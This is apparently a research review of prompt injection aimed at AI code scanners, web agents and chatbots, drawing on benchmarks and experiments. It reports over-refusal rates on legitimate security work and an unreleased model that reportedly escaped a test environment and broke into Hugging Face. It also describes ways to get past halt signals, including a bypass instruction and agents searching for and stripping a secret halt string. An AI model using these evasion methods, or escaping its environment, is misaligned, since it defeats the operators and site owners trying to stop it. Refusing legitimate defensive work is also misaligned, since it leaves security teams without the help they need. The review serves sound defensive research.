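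The samples are equally weak evidence that the technique works, because adding a comment takes an attacker little effort and little is lost if it fails. Cohen's tests are the best evidence so far. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis of a real Shai-Hulud sample in every set-up he tried, but he tested chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, not a scanner that a company relied on.

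## Tests of whether planted text stops code analysis

Cohen's tests suggest that a passage about weapons stops Claude from analysing a file. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted similar text in a harmless JavaScript program, but Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed the text and analysed the program anyway. Guzmán Lorenzo finished these experiments about ten weeks before Cohen published his tests.

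Two other teams have run related tests. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to make small open-weight models refuse to analyse Python programs. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) planted text in phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) to disrupt the models that check them. The table compares the four sets of tests. A run is one file sent to one model once.

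| Test | Model and access | Planted material | Files and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Claude through its chatbot, API and Claude Code | Weapons text above real malware | One file | Guardrail blocked every route |
| Cohen | Gemini through its chatbot and API | Same | One file | Chatbot found the malware, API guardrail blocked the response |
| Cohen | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Same | One file | All finished the analysis |
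| Guzmán Lorenzo | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Weapons text in a harmless program | Two files, one run each | No refusals |
| Guzmán Lorenzo | Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 through the API | Readable functions that behave like malware | One file, three runs per model | Refusals in all six runs |
| Guzmán Lorenzo | Claude Opus 4.6 through the API | Malware-like functions and misleading variable names | One file, five runs | Refusals in all five runs |
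| Rao and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B | Unused code with a security flaw, and an order not to analyse it | Ten files, three runs each per model | Refusals in under half of each model's 30 responses |
| Koide and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B through cloud services | Five kinds of text, one of them meant to cause refusals | 2,000 pages per model | No correct verdict on 40% to 85% of pages |

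### One malware file, several products

Cohen gave every system the same Shai-Hulud file. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen read all of it and reported both the disguised payload and the planted text. With those three, the planted text backfired by making the file look more suspicious.

Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a guardrail was in front of the model, not on which model was smarter. Gemini is his best evidence because the chatbot and the API come from the same company, but only the API blocked the file. But the two may have run different versions of the model with different standing instructions. Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default, so one of its permanent protections may have caused the block.

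The results for the other systems are harder to interpret. Qwen probably had no guardrail, because Cohen ran it on a local machine with Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. ChatGPT does have extra safety checks, so a guardrail may have examined the file and let it through. If so, Claude and ChatGPT differed because their guardrails classify a file like this one differently, and a developer can't predict the result just from knowing whether a product has a guardrail.

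A bigger gap in the test is that the file contained real malware as well as the text about weapons, and Cohen doesn't report a result for the malware alone. Claude's guardrails also cover cybersecurity, and in April security researchers were complaining that Claude Code had begun blocking their work. Rašić (2026), in *Personal digital sovereignty*, writes that since June Claude Code has been switching to an older model whenever a message looks like cybersecurity, as it did when one developer was fixing a bug in their own password manager. A guardrail that sensitive might well react to a request to analyze a worm, regardless of the comment above the code.

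The answers that disappeared from Cohen's screen had already mentioned both the malware and the planted text. Either could have set off the guardrail, so the disappearances don't show whether the planted text was the cause.

Malware does not always trigger Claude's guardrails, though. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a planted cover story meant to make a model judge malware harmless, not refuse to analyze it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave verdicts on malicious programs in these tests. But the researchers gave the models facts extracted from each program, such as the system functions it uses and the text it contains, and a guardrail may respond differently to those than to 5 million characters of disguised code.

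### Weapons text in a harmless program

Guzmán Lorenzo was not mainly studying refusals. He runs a website and was looking for ways to make its JavaScript harder for language models to understand and copy. His main question was whether misleading variable names would survive when Claude deobfuscated a program, meaning that it turned disguised code back into readable code. (They usually did, even when he warned Claude that the names might be false.)

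He first ran 28 exploratory tests in Claude Code, once each. He then did 192 runs through the API, without tools, repeating each test three to six times.

The text about weapons appeared only in the first stage. Guzmán Lorenzo put it in a program that arranges a network of points by simulating forces between them. The weapons text was the only addition to one file, while another also had other planted material, including false comments and legal threats. Claude analysed both without refusing. In all seven tests of inert text, it identified the additions as dead code (code that never runs) or as a prompt injection.

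Two runs are too few to show that the text is harmless to a scanner. If each run had a 50% chance of ending in a refusal, both would still finish 25% of the time, and at 75%, about 6% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a trigger that works in half of all runs, but not with one that works every time, as the text in Cohen's file seemed to with Claude.

### Code that behaves like malware

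Working code had a much stronger effect than inert text. In the API runs, Guzmán Lorenzo added readable functions that assembled stolen credentials, ransom notes and lists of software flaws to attack. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs. When he added the planted material layer by layer, Opus analysed the file routinely until the layers included malware-like functions, then refused outright.

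Alarming function names alone did not make Claude refuse. When functions had names associated with stealing passwords but only calculated distances, Claude described them as "physics with edgy names". It refused when the functions did something it could not explain as part of the simulation.

Guzmán Lorenzo also reports that disguising the malware-like functions reversed the refusal. In a single run, Claude Code treated the disguised file as a forensic problem and recovered the code. But one of his API results makes it doubtful that the disguise was the reason. When he disguised the file that combined malware-like functions with misleading names, Opus refused it in all five API runs. Claude Code accepted the same combination in the one run he tried. The access route may therefore matter more than the disguise, because an agent with tools can examine a file in stages, while a model without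 tools has to respond to all of it at once. No test has separated the effect of the disguise from that of the access route.

Some of the refusals in the table may be warnings that the file is dangerous. His scoring program marked an API response as a refusal if it contained certain keywords or phrases, including "malware", "do not run" and "compromised", and a good analysis could easily contain all three. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the program each time, but he was the only judge and had designed the tests himself.

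If a model refuses to help and says the file is malware, a scanner could treat that refusal as a malware verdict. A guardrail block like those in Cohen's test usually contains no such explanation. Keyword scoring would miss a block that returned no text, so the refusals Guzmán Lorenzo counted probably came from the model itself.

Trained refusals can also be less final than guardrail blocks. When Claude Code refused to analyse one version of the website's own script, which contained hidden malware-like functions, Guzmán Lorenzo pressed it and it continued. A guardrail would probably have blocked the follow-up message too. Recovering the code's structure took 13.5 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for a disguised program with nothing planted in it.

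### Refusals counted with other failures

Rao and colleagues also wanted to protect code from analysis. In a preliminary test, they added a block that would never run to ten Python programs from a public collection. The block contained an example of command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. They also included a comment describing the code as dangerous, with an instruction for the model to return the original code instead of analysing it.

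Both models refused in some, but fewer than half, of their 30 responses. These refusals may not all come from safety training, because the test can't distinguish a model that obeyed the order from one that declined because the code looked harmful.

The finished system, Acoda, combines eight ways of altering a program and searches for the most effective mixture. It succeeded up to 70% of the time on models that included GPT-4o. That figure is not a refusal rate, because success includes cases in which the model misunderstood the code, which several of the eight methods aim to cause. For example, one method that doesn't involve a refusal adds a false summary of what the program does. Another inserts the special markers that models use to end a response, which made DeepSeek-Coder stop in the middle of its answer.

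The same caution applies to Fetterman's figure from Talos, a success rate of about 35% for the best techniques. The successes include clean verdicts, and it is unclear how many, if any, were refusals.

In the much larger phishing test, Koide and colleagues wrote 25 messages and placed each in eight parts of fake login pages for ten brands, which gave 2,000 pages. Some messages were meant to trigger a refusal, either with requests for violent or illegal material or with phrases typical of prompt injection. Others claimed the page was a training exercise, gave the model a new role, asked for the answer in the wrong format or tried to overload the model with extra work.

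The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model did anything other than correctly report a phishing page. With a short, simple prompt, GPT-5 failed on 39.9% of pages, Gemma 3 on 64.7%, Grok 4 Fast on 65.1% and Llama 4 Maverick on 84.7%. Some failures were refusals, but the most effective text claimed that the page was a training exercise, which is meant to make the model judge the page safe. On real phishing pages, the researchers tested three of the five kinds of text and left out the kind meant to cause refusals.

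In this experiment, unlike Cohen's, the researchers also tested the models on the pages with nothing planted in them, five times for each combination of model and prompt. Every response was correct, so the planted text caused the failures. But a fake login page contains little that would trigger a guardrail by itself, so the result doesn't show how often a model would refuse to examine real malware with nothing added.

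### Security work with nothing planted

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of ordinary refusals. It covers 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, although all were for legitimate defensive work.

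The refusal rate varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an attack. They refused no requests to analyse logs. Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

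Campbell and colleagues' figures include outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and responses too general to be useful. A harness would normally count those general responses as answers. The models also date from 2024, and the students typed questions rather than sending files to a scanner. It would be a mistake to subtract 34.3% from a more recent result and attribute the rest to trigger text.

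The study still shows why tests need a comparison without the planted text. If a model refuses a third of malware questions anyway, a test that reports only refusals of files with planted text will exaggerate the text's effect.

Current rates could be higher or lower. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that the newest models have tighter guardrails, but it gives examples rather than a refusal rate. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response.

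In *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026), Cisco Talos later compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that setting a model to reason for longer sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses. An operator who raises the setting to get a better analysis could therefore get more refusals, although Talos doesn't attribute the refusals to anything planted in the material.

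### Explanations with some evidence

The results may conflict because of differences in what the planted material does or in how the user words the request. Researchers have tested both explanations, at least in part.

The evidence that working code triggers refusals more readily than inert text is stronger for trained refusals than for guardrails. Opus 4.6 ignored inert text but refused malware-like functions in the same kind of program. However, the inert text was tested through Claude Code and the repeated tests of working code used the API, so the setup may account for some of the difference. Nobody has made the same comparison for guardrails. A guardrail that classifies text by subject may respond the same way whether or not the code can run, which would explain how a comment could stop Claude in Cohen's test.

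The wording of the request had a large effect in Guzmán Lorenzo's API tests, which used a program with misleading variable names and no malware. When he simply asked Opus 4.6 to deobfuscate it, the model never refused in five runs. It refused once in five runs when the request was framed around a practical purpose, and in all five when it was framed around security. The scoring makes the last figure uncertain, because an answer to a question about security is likely to contain the word "malware" even if it says there isn't any, though his hand check included responses from this group.

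Campbell and colleagues also found that refusal rates varied with a prompt's wording. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which the student claimed to have permission, such as by mentioning the competition, against 11.6% of those without such a claim. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate these claims with attempts to trick them. Removing the claims from refused prompts lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may have come from asking again, since a model doesn't always give the same response twice.

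Prompts that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of permission were refused most often, 50% of the time. Judging from the paper's other percentages, there were only about ten such prompts, too few for this rate to mean much.

Suspicious words and claims of permission predicted which prompts the models would refuse only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. If current models behave similarly, trigger text has to change what the whole request seems to be about, and a short comment in a very long file might not do that. This is a guess, because the researchers studied short questions from people.

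In the phishing tests, a more detailed prompt cut GPT-5's failures from 39.9% to 10.1% but raised Grok's from 65.1% to 76.2%. A prompt that protects one scanner could make another worse. These figures cover every kind of failure. None of the published tests appears to have varied the request around a fixed passage about weapons.

### Explanations that are still guesses

The dates of the tests may explain why the results differ. Guzmán Lorenzo finished testing on 5 April, using Opus 4.6. Cohen published on 15 June, the month Anthropic launched Fable 5, and his post refers to "Claude" without naming a version. He warns that the results will change as vendors adjust their guardrails. Rašić's account of Claude Code switching models since June also suggests a change, but it concerns cybersecurity, not weapons.

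Claude already had guardrails in April, so a less sensitive guardrail is a more plausible explanation than no guardrail. A simple test would be to run Cohen's file on Opus 4.6, or Guzmán Lorenzo's two files on a newer model, but no one seems to have published the results.

The passages also differed. The Shai-Hulud file opened with a long fake briefing about weapons, whereas Guzmán Lorenzo describes his text as "system prompts" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. A guardrail might block one and allow the other because of differences in length, detail or exact subject. The Shai-Hulud text also sat above a worm, while the other was in a drawing program. A guardrail that evaluates the whole context could be much more likely to block weapons text combined with malware than either alone.

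More capable models may be better at recognising that text is inert. This would explain why two small models sometimes refused because of code that could never run, while Opus 4.6 dismissed such text. But the comparison is weak because Rao and colleagues' comment included an order, and the files and requests were different.

Small samples alone could explain some of the disagreement. Even if the true refusal rate were only 50%, three refusals in three runs would happen one time in eight, and five in five about 3% of the time. Repeating a run shows how much a model's responses to one file vary, but not whether a different file would produce the same result, and the findings on Claude come from very few files.

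The most likely explanation is that the two researchers mostly observed different kinds of refusal. Guzmán Lorenzo's model assessed what the code did and ignored irrelevant text, while the guardrail in Cohen's test was triggered by something in a file that the model had already interpreted correctly. This doesn't explain why no guardrail reacted to the weapons text in April, so either at least one of the guesses above is also true or Guzmán Lorenzo's two runs avoided triggering one by chance.

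An experiment to settle whether the passage about weapons stops analysis would need four files: the malware with and without the passage, and a harmless program with and without it. A researcher could send each file to one fixed version of a model 20 or 30 times and record the stop reason and the response text. Comparing the results for the two malware files would show how the passage changes the model's response to malware. Comparing the two harmless files would show whether the passage has an effect without malware. Cisco Talos advises security teams to test models repeatedly on representative cases, with the prompts and tools their analysts use, and to track how often they get a usable answer. Teams that do this could add the four files to their tests.

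## Experiments in stopping unwanted web agents

Website owners who want to turn away an AI agent have to make it abandon a job its user has already given it, whereas a malware author only needs a model to stop reading one file. The owners control only the page. They can't see the agent's instructions, and they usually don't know which company's model it runs on.

Some website owners already plant instructions for agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,300 confirmed cases of planted instructions in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one address in 78,000. Some were attacks and others were defences against agents. The count covers every kind of planted instruction, so it doesn't show how many pages carry text meant to cause a refusal.

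The fullest test of such text is KILLBENCH, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. It measures whether page content alone can stop an agent that is doing something harmful.

### What KILLBENCH tests

The benchmark has 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal details from a staff directory, writing divisive posts or probing an online shop for security holes. They come from 55 basic requests, each reworded in ten ways because models refused many of the blunt versions before reaching the planted text. Another 250 tasks are harmless, for comparison. Every task runs on test copies of websites.

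The researchers set up four kinds of agent:

- The default agent reads a text version of each page.
- The multimodal agent also uses images of the page.
- The bypass agent has standing instructions from its operator to ignore any signal to halt that it finds on a page.
- The uncensored agent runs on a version of Qwen3.5 that someone has altered to remove its safety training.

They ran the first three on GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, which with the uncensored agent makes 13 combinations. On each they tried four kinds of planted text. One was a direct order to halt, disguised as an official system message. Another was an optimised suffix, a string of near-gibberish found by automated search on a small Llama model. A legal notice cited American, British and European law against unauthorised access. The last, called AutoGuard, was a text that the researchers produced by trial and error:

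1. One model writes a candidate text, and a test agent attempts a harmful task on a page that contains it. A second model reports whether the agent stopped, and the first revises the text.
2. Texts that have worked at least once go into a library of 100.
3. A selection algorithm tries the texts on many agents and tasks. It gradually favours those that halt more agents, with extra credit for difficult cases.
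4. The text with the best record becomes the final version, which then stays the same for every task and model.

The agents used in this process ran on different models from those in the final test.

Planted text can fail because the agent never reads it or because the agent reads it and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only the second kind of failure. To isolate it, the researchers always put the text on the second page of a run and used the same software to convert pages for the model, so every agent that reached that page saw the text. The results are therefore upper limits on how well the text would work on a real site, where an agent might skip the page, cut it short or convert it differently. Kingsbury's trouble getting Anthropic's test string through to Claude shows that these differences can matter a good deal.

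The main measure is a conditional halt rate. Let H be the share of all runs in which the agent stops on meeting the planted text, and R the share in which it refuses before seeing it. Then

conditional halt rate = H / (1 − R).

With the halt order, the default agent on GPT-5.2 had H = 72.4% and R = 25.1%, which gives a conditional rate of 72.4 / 74.9, or about 97%. Grok 4.3 had a higher H, 84.7%, but it rarely refused by itself, so its conditional rate was only 89%. Judged by H alone, GPT-5.2 would look harder to halt than Grok, when it was easier.

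An agent counts as halted only if it keeps refusing when the harness prompts it again, up to three times. A language model classified steps as refusals or not, and its labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100.

### How often the agents stopped

The table gives the conditional halt rate, in per cent, for every combination.

| Agent | Model | Learned text | Halt order | Legal notice | Suffix |
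|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.2 | 82.8 | 96.6 | 73.5 | 11.0 |
| Default | Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 89.4 | 27.9 | 5.0 |
| Default | Qwen3.6 | 47.8 | 44.9 | 14.1 | 1.9 |
| Default | Gemma 4 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Multimodal | GPT-5.2 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 37.0 | 6.6 |
| Multimodal | Grok 4.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 64.3 | 5.7 |
| Multimodal | Qwen3.6 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 32.1 | 2.8 |
| Multimodal | Gemma 4 | 25.7 | 17.3 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
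| Bypass | GPT-5.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 7.4 |
| Bypass | Grok 4.3 | 32.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Bypass | Qwen3.6 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Bypass | Gemma 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uncensored | Qwen3.5 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the 13 combinations, the learned text halted 47.1% of runs, the halt order 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the suffix 3.7%. The highest rate was 98.11%, for the learned text against the multimodal agent on Grok 4.3. The model mattered as much as the text, since no text halted much more than a quarter of Gemma 4's runs.

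The learned text led narrowly, but it did much better on the three kinds of harmful task the researchers used to develop it than on the other five. Their detailed results imply that, with the default agent on Qwen3.6, it halted 74% of runs on those three kinds and 12% on the others. Some of that gap comes from the tasks themselves, because the halt order, which involved no training, also fell, from 58% to 25%. But on the other five kinds, the order halted about twice as many runs as the learned text, and on Gemma 4 its lead there was larger, at 34% against 5%. A site owner who can't predict what agents will be asked to do might be better off with the order.

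Even on the same Llama model and in the same kind of context that the researchers had used to find it, the suffix halted only 14% of runs. The rate fell to 3% on another model and to 2.4% on other kinds of task. A site owner would face a different model and a different kind of task at once.

Each figure comes from a single set of runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. In the comparison runs, which had nothing planted, Qwen3.6 completed 60.5% of the harmful tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 37.8%. Oddly, the figures were higher with the nearly useless suffix on the page, at 88% to 91% for Qwen3.6 and 57% to 65% for GPT-5.2. The gibberish may have distracted the models from judging the task, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. The conditional rate doesn't depend on the comparison runs, but subtracting one from the other would be an unreliable way to estimate how many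 halts a text caused.

The bypass agent's results are the most discouraging for site owners. Its standing instruction to ignore halt signals cut the halt order's average from 62.9% to 7.7% and the learned text's from 56.8% to 16.4%. Anyone who runs an agent for a harmful purpose can write such an instruction, and would have good reason to once sites began using these texts. Page text seems most likely to stop agents whose operators haven't thought about it.

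### Safety judgement or obedience

KILLBENCH counts a halt whether the agent judged its task to be wrong or obeyed an instruction on the page, but the reason affects how long planted text will keep working. Vendors are training models to ignore instructions in outside material, so agents should become less likely to halt because a page tells them to, though they might still halt on safety grounds.

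Lee and colleagues attribute the halt order's effect to obedience and argue that the learned text leads the model to judge its own task illegitimate. Some evidence supports this. The learned text worked about twice as well as the halt order against the bypass agent, which had been told not to obey the page. The legal notice halted 73% of runs on GPT-5.2 but almost none on the uncensored agent, as one would expect if the notice depends on a respect for the law that models learn in safety training.

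The wording of the texts makes the distinction much less clear. The learned text is an instruction to refuse every task, whatever its subject, and then end the session. The researchers describe the legal notice as free of instructions aimed at language models, yet one of its paragraphs is a direct instruction to AI systems to stop at once. The strongest evidence for obedience comes from the uncensored agent. Its safety training had been removed, so it had little basis for a safety judgement, but the learned text still halted it in 39.5% of runs, slightly more often than the order did.

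When the default agent halted on the learned text, its written reasoning cited that text as the cause about 90% of the time. This shows that the text had an effect, but not whether it persuaded the agent or the agent obeyed it as an order. A better test would compare a notice that only states who may use the site with one that only gives an order.

If much of the effect is obedience, ordinary security measures will weaken it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lists several that developers can add to a web agent. Some classify page content as malicious before the agent acts on it, some check whether each proposed action fits the user's request, and some warn the agent to reject instructions that conflict with the user's goal. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark in which some detectors caught explicit instructions but largely missed attacks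 that contained none. The halt order is therefore the easiest of the four texts to catch, and a legal notice with its order removed might be the hardest. These defences don't distinguish a site owner's planted text from a criminal's, and a harmful agent can use them as easily as a legitimate one.

### What happens to harmless agents

A shop might want to stop agents that probe it for security holes and still welcome those that buy things. None of the four texts managed this. The researchers ran the 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 and worked out a cost for each text, meaning the percentage points of harmless success lost for every point of harmful runs halted. With nothing planted, the agent completed 78.66% of the harmless tasks. With the learned text it completed 22.00%, and the same text halted 49.96% of GPT-5.2's harmful runs, so the cost was

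(78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 = 1.13.

| Planted text | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful runs halted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.66% | – | – |
| Learned text | 22.00% | 49.96% | 1.13 |
| Halt order | 0.80% | 52.90% | 1.47 |
| Legal notice | 1.60% | 31.88% | 2.42 |
| Suffix | 48.39% | 6.12% | 4.95 |

The learned text lost the fewest points for each 1% of harmful runs it halted, and Lee and colleagues call it the most efficient of the four. All four texts did worse than chance by this measure. A text that stopped half of all agents at random would halt 50% of harmful runs and lose half of the 78.66 points, or 0.79 points for each 1% halted.

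The measure is somewhat unfair to them because its halt rates are averaged over three set-ups, one of which is the bypass agent, and include runs in which the agent refused before it saw the text. The default agent's conditional rates are a fairer comparison. By those rates, the learned text was slightly selective, halting 83% of the harmful runs and 72% of the harmless runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The halt order stopped nearly all of both, at 97% and 99% respectively.

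The legal notice halted 73% of harmful runs but prevented 98% of harmless successes, the opposite of what an owner would want. One likely reason is that the researchers had worded the harmful requests to keep the model from refusing, while the harmless requests contained nothing to counter the notice. People who misuse agents would probably word their requests similarly, so such a notice may stop harmless agents more effectively than malicious ones.

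Irrelevant text on a page can apparently make an agent do its job badly without making it refuse. The suffix stopped few harmful runs, but success on harmless tasks fell by 30 points when it was on the page. The researchers did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded, because planted text might have caused the agent to fail at them in the same way.

An owner who wants no agents can accept these losses. For other owners, the researchers suggest planting the text only where an agent could do the most damage, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. They also propose text that would stop an agent only if it has been given certain tasks. Such text would have to get the model to assess its user's request, which a malicious user can disguise. In the longer run, they favour a standard way for sites to state rules that agents must follow, with planted text as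 a stopgap.

### Pages that answer engines won't describe

Some website owners don't mind visits from AI systems but object when a chatbot passes on their work so that nobody needs to read the original. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, Zhong, Kafai and colleagues (2025) tried to make chatbots with web access withhold a page's contents. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Baidu's ERNIE with ten questions about each of 12 personal homepages. Ten of the homepages were about invented people, and two belonged to real people who had agreed.

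The researchers had one model write the planted text, then questioned a chatbot about the page as persistently as they could. They gave the chatbot's answers to the first model so it could improve the text in stages. Most versions sat in parts of the page's code that a browser doesn't display.

The first version, a general privacy notice, almost never worked. GPT-4o mini declined 10% of questions about the pages on one hosting service, and every other refusal rate was zero. The second version was an instruction to decline, with a sentence for the chatbot to use as its reply. With this version, GPT-4o declined 97% to 98% of questions, GPT-4o mini declined all of them, and ERNIE declined 70% to 100%. Gemini declined 87.5%, but it could open only the two real homepages.

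In the KILLBENCH results, a notice that stated a policy had almost no effect, and nearly all of the effect came from adding an instruction with a scripted reply. At least for these older models, obedience explains the refusals better than respect for the owner's wishes.

Users could often get a chatbot to stop refusing by telling it to ignore the site's policy. On one hosting service, GPT-4o then kept refusing only 34.5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 42.1%. A third version of the policy repeated the rules and said that there were no exceptions, which raised GPT-4o's refusal rate above 90% and GPT-4o mini's to nearly 100%. In those cases the models followed a stranger's web page over an explicit request from the user. Vendors are trying to train their models not to do this, so the rates may well be lower today.

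The study's results for two reasoning models weakly support the same conclusion. On the invented homepages, the second version worked 61.6% of the time on o3 and o4-mini, against 95.1% on the two GPT-4o models. On the real homepages, the rates were close, at 82.5% and 85%. The text still worked better than robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. Robots.txt had no effect on the invented sites, and on the real ones it kept out the GPT-4o models 52.4% of the time and the reasoning models 22.7%.

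Text at the top of a page worked up to 100% of the time, compared with 15% to 25% in the middle and 5% to 10% at the bottom. Text in the page's hidden description fields had no effect on Gemini, which responded only to transparent text in the body. KILLBENCH doesn't test these placement problems because it fixes how the text reaches the agent. Position might matter less for a guardrail that checks the whole context, but neither study planted text aimed at a guardrail.

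Zhong and colleagues also tried making chatbots reveal only selected facts or send the user to another address. With the second version, the GPT-4o models revealed only the selected facts 81% to 100% of the time and redirected the user 54% to 100% of the time. A site owner who wants readers may find either result more useful than a refusal. But in all these tests, the users asked about a particular page. A chatbot answering a general question could get the same facts from another site, as retrieval systems did when other documents repeated the answer an attacker was trying to suppress.

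### Misleading an attacking agent

Defenders can also use planted text to keep an agent busy. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that defends computers against attacks by AI agents. Mantis encourages the agent to continue its attack in the wrong place, and never asks it to give up.

Mantis runs fake services beside the real ones, such as a file server that lets anyone log in or a web page with an obvious security hole. When an agent breaks into one, the fake service replies with text saying that the attack has nearly succeeded and giving a next step. A person using an ordinary terminal or browser doesn't see this text. The researchers found that these messages worked better than telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, because they fit what the agent is already trying to do.

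The next step depends on the defender's aim. One version leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names. Each folder can list thousands more, so the agent fills its context with useless text and runs up its operator's bill. The other version gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Agents often rejected openly dangerous commands, so the researchers had them download and run a file without looking inside. Breaking into an attacker's computer raises legal problems, and the researchers did it only on sealed test machines.

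The tests of Mantis used three attacking agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice computers with simple flaws. Without Mantis, the agents broke in six to ten times out of ten, depending on the agent and the computer. With it, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its own aim in about 95%. Unlike KILLBENCH's halt rates, these figures include runs in which the agent never read the planted text, because some agents couldn't exploit the fake web page and attacked the real service instead.

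Mantis also largely avoids affecting harmless agents, because its text appears only after a break-in, and a customer's agent has no reason to break into anything. This requires a clear sign of bad intent, which a site doesn't get when an agent copies its public pages, since copying a page looks much like reading it. A misled agent doesn't refuse, so its operator may not realise for some time that anything is wrong. A halt is easier to notice, and the operator can then restart the agent with better instructions.

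The 95% figure is old. It comes from old models on easy targets, and the attackers weren't expecting decoys. But Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) have since taken up the approach in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which also used planted text against attacking agents. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), its traps send agents after false leads, use up their budgets and cause them to report wrong findings. No published test seems to have compared the effects of halting and misleading the same agents.

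### A reserved halt token

All these methods depend on finding words that happen to work on somebody else's model. A vendor could remove the guesswork by training its models to end their turn whenever a reserved string, or a single reserved token, appears anywhere in the context. Supporters of the idea would put the string in files that no agent should open, such as those holding passwords or test environment settings. As with Anthropic's test string, an agent that read it could not continue until someone removed the string from its context.

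A harness could also halt the model with a simple text search, which requires no training. The argument for training is that the model would then halt in any harness. A model that can edit its own harness could delete the search, and someone who copied the model could run it without the search.

A secret trigger string is a poor fit for website owners because it could leak. To stop visiting agents, vendors would have to give the string to millions of sites, and by then malware authors would have it too. Nobody in the debate has suggested a reliable way to prevent this, so a string kept secret inside one company is more practical.

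Even a secret string might not stop a group of agents that can keep working after losing some members. If an agent halts while reading a 1,000-line file, the others can send one agent to read the first half and see whether it stops, then repeat the test on whichever half contains the string. About ten rounds would find the line, and the group could then filter the string out of everything it read. Defenders could slow the search by using several strings that look like ordinary random identifiers, and the remaining agents might never work out why the others had stopped. An agent that already had a rough description of the string could use a tool to remove it before reading a file.

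The debate over the token has produced no experiments on any of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers also don't yet know whether people can use emergency stops in general to halt a system designed to evade them. KILLBENCH's bypass agent is a mild example of such a system, and one added instruction was enough to get it past most of the page text meant to stop it.

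## Keeping a refusal from ending the job

People who run legitimate scanners and agents can instruct them to ignore any signal to halt, as KILLBENCH does with its bypass agent. This may help when the model itself decides whether to continue, but it can't stop a guardrail from blocking the context. Operators therefore need ways to recover from refusals as well as prevent them.

The table lists seven countermeasures that security companies and developers recommend or already use.

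| Countermeasure | Does it stop the refusal? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text as data | Sometimes, if the model itself would have refused | A guardrail may still block the text |
| Remove known triggers | Yes, if the software recognises them | New wording gets through |
| Prune the history | It stops repeats, not the first refusal | The harness has to find the trigger |
| Use a second model | No, but the other model may finish the job | The other model may refuse too |
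| Record "no result" and escalate | No | Somebody has to review the file |
| Keep non-AI detection | No | Fixed rules miss unfamiliar malware |
| Treat planted text as suspicious | No | Some harmless files contain it |

### Labelling and removing the text

Cohen advises putting the file inside a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything in the block is material to analyse, not a request. This adds almost no overhead. The harness should use a marker that the file's author can't guess, because otherwise the planted text could include a fake end to the block.

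Cohen doesn't report trying the label on the file that Claude's guardrail blocked, so there is no direct evidence that it would have helped. The label should work best when a model might mistake a planted request for the user's own, but a guardrail may still react to a passage about weapons even if it is labeled.

A fixed trigger string is easier to remove reliably than prose. Clawdbot's developers, for example, filtered out Anthropic's test string. To remove planted prose, a scanner could delete all the comments from a program before a model reads it. In Raj's copy of the Hades payload, that would have removed the fake briefing and left the working code on line 101 untouched. It would also have removed the planted text from FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker.

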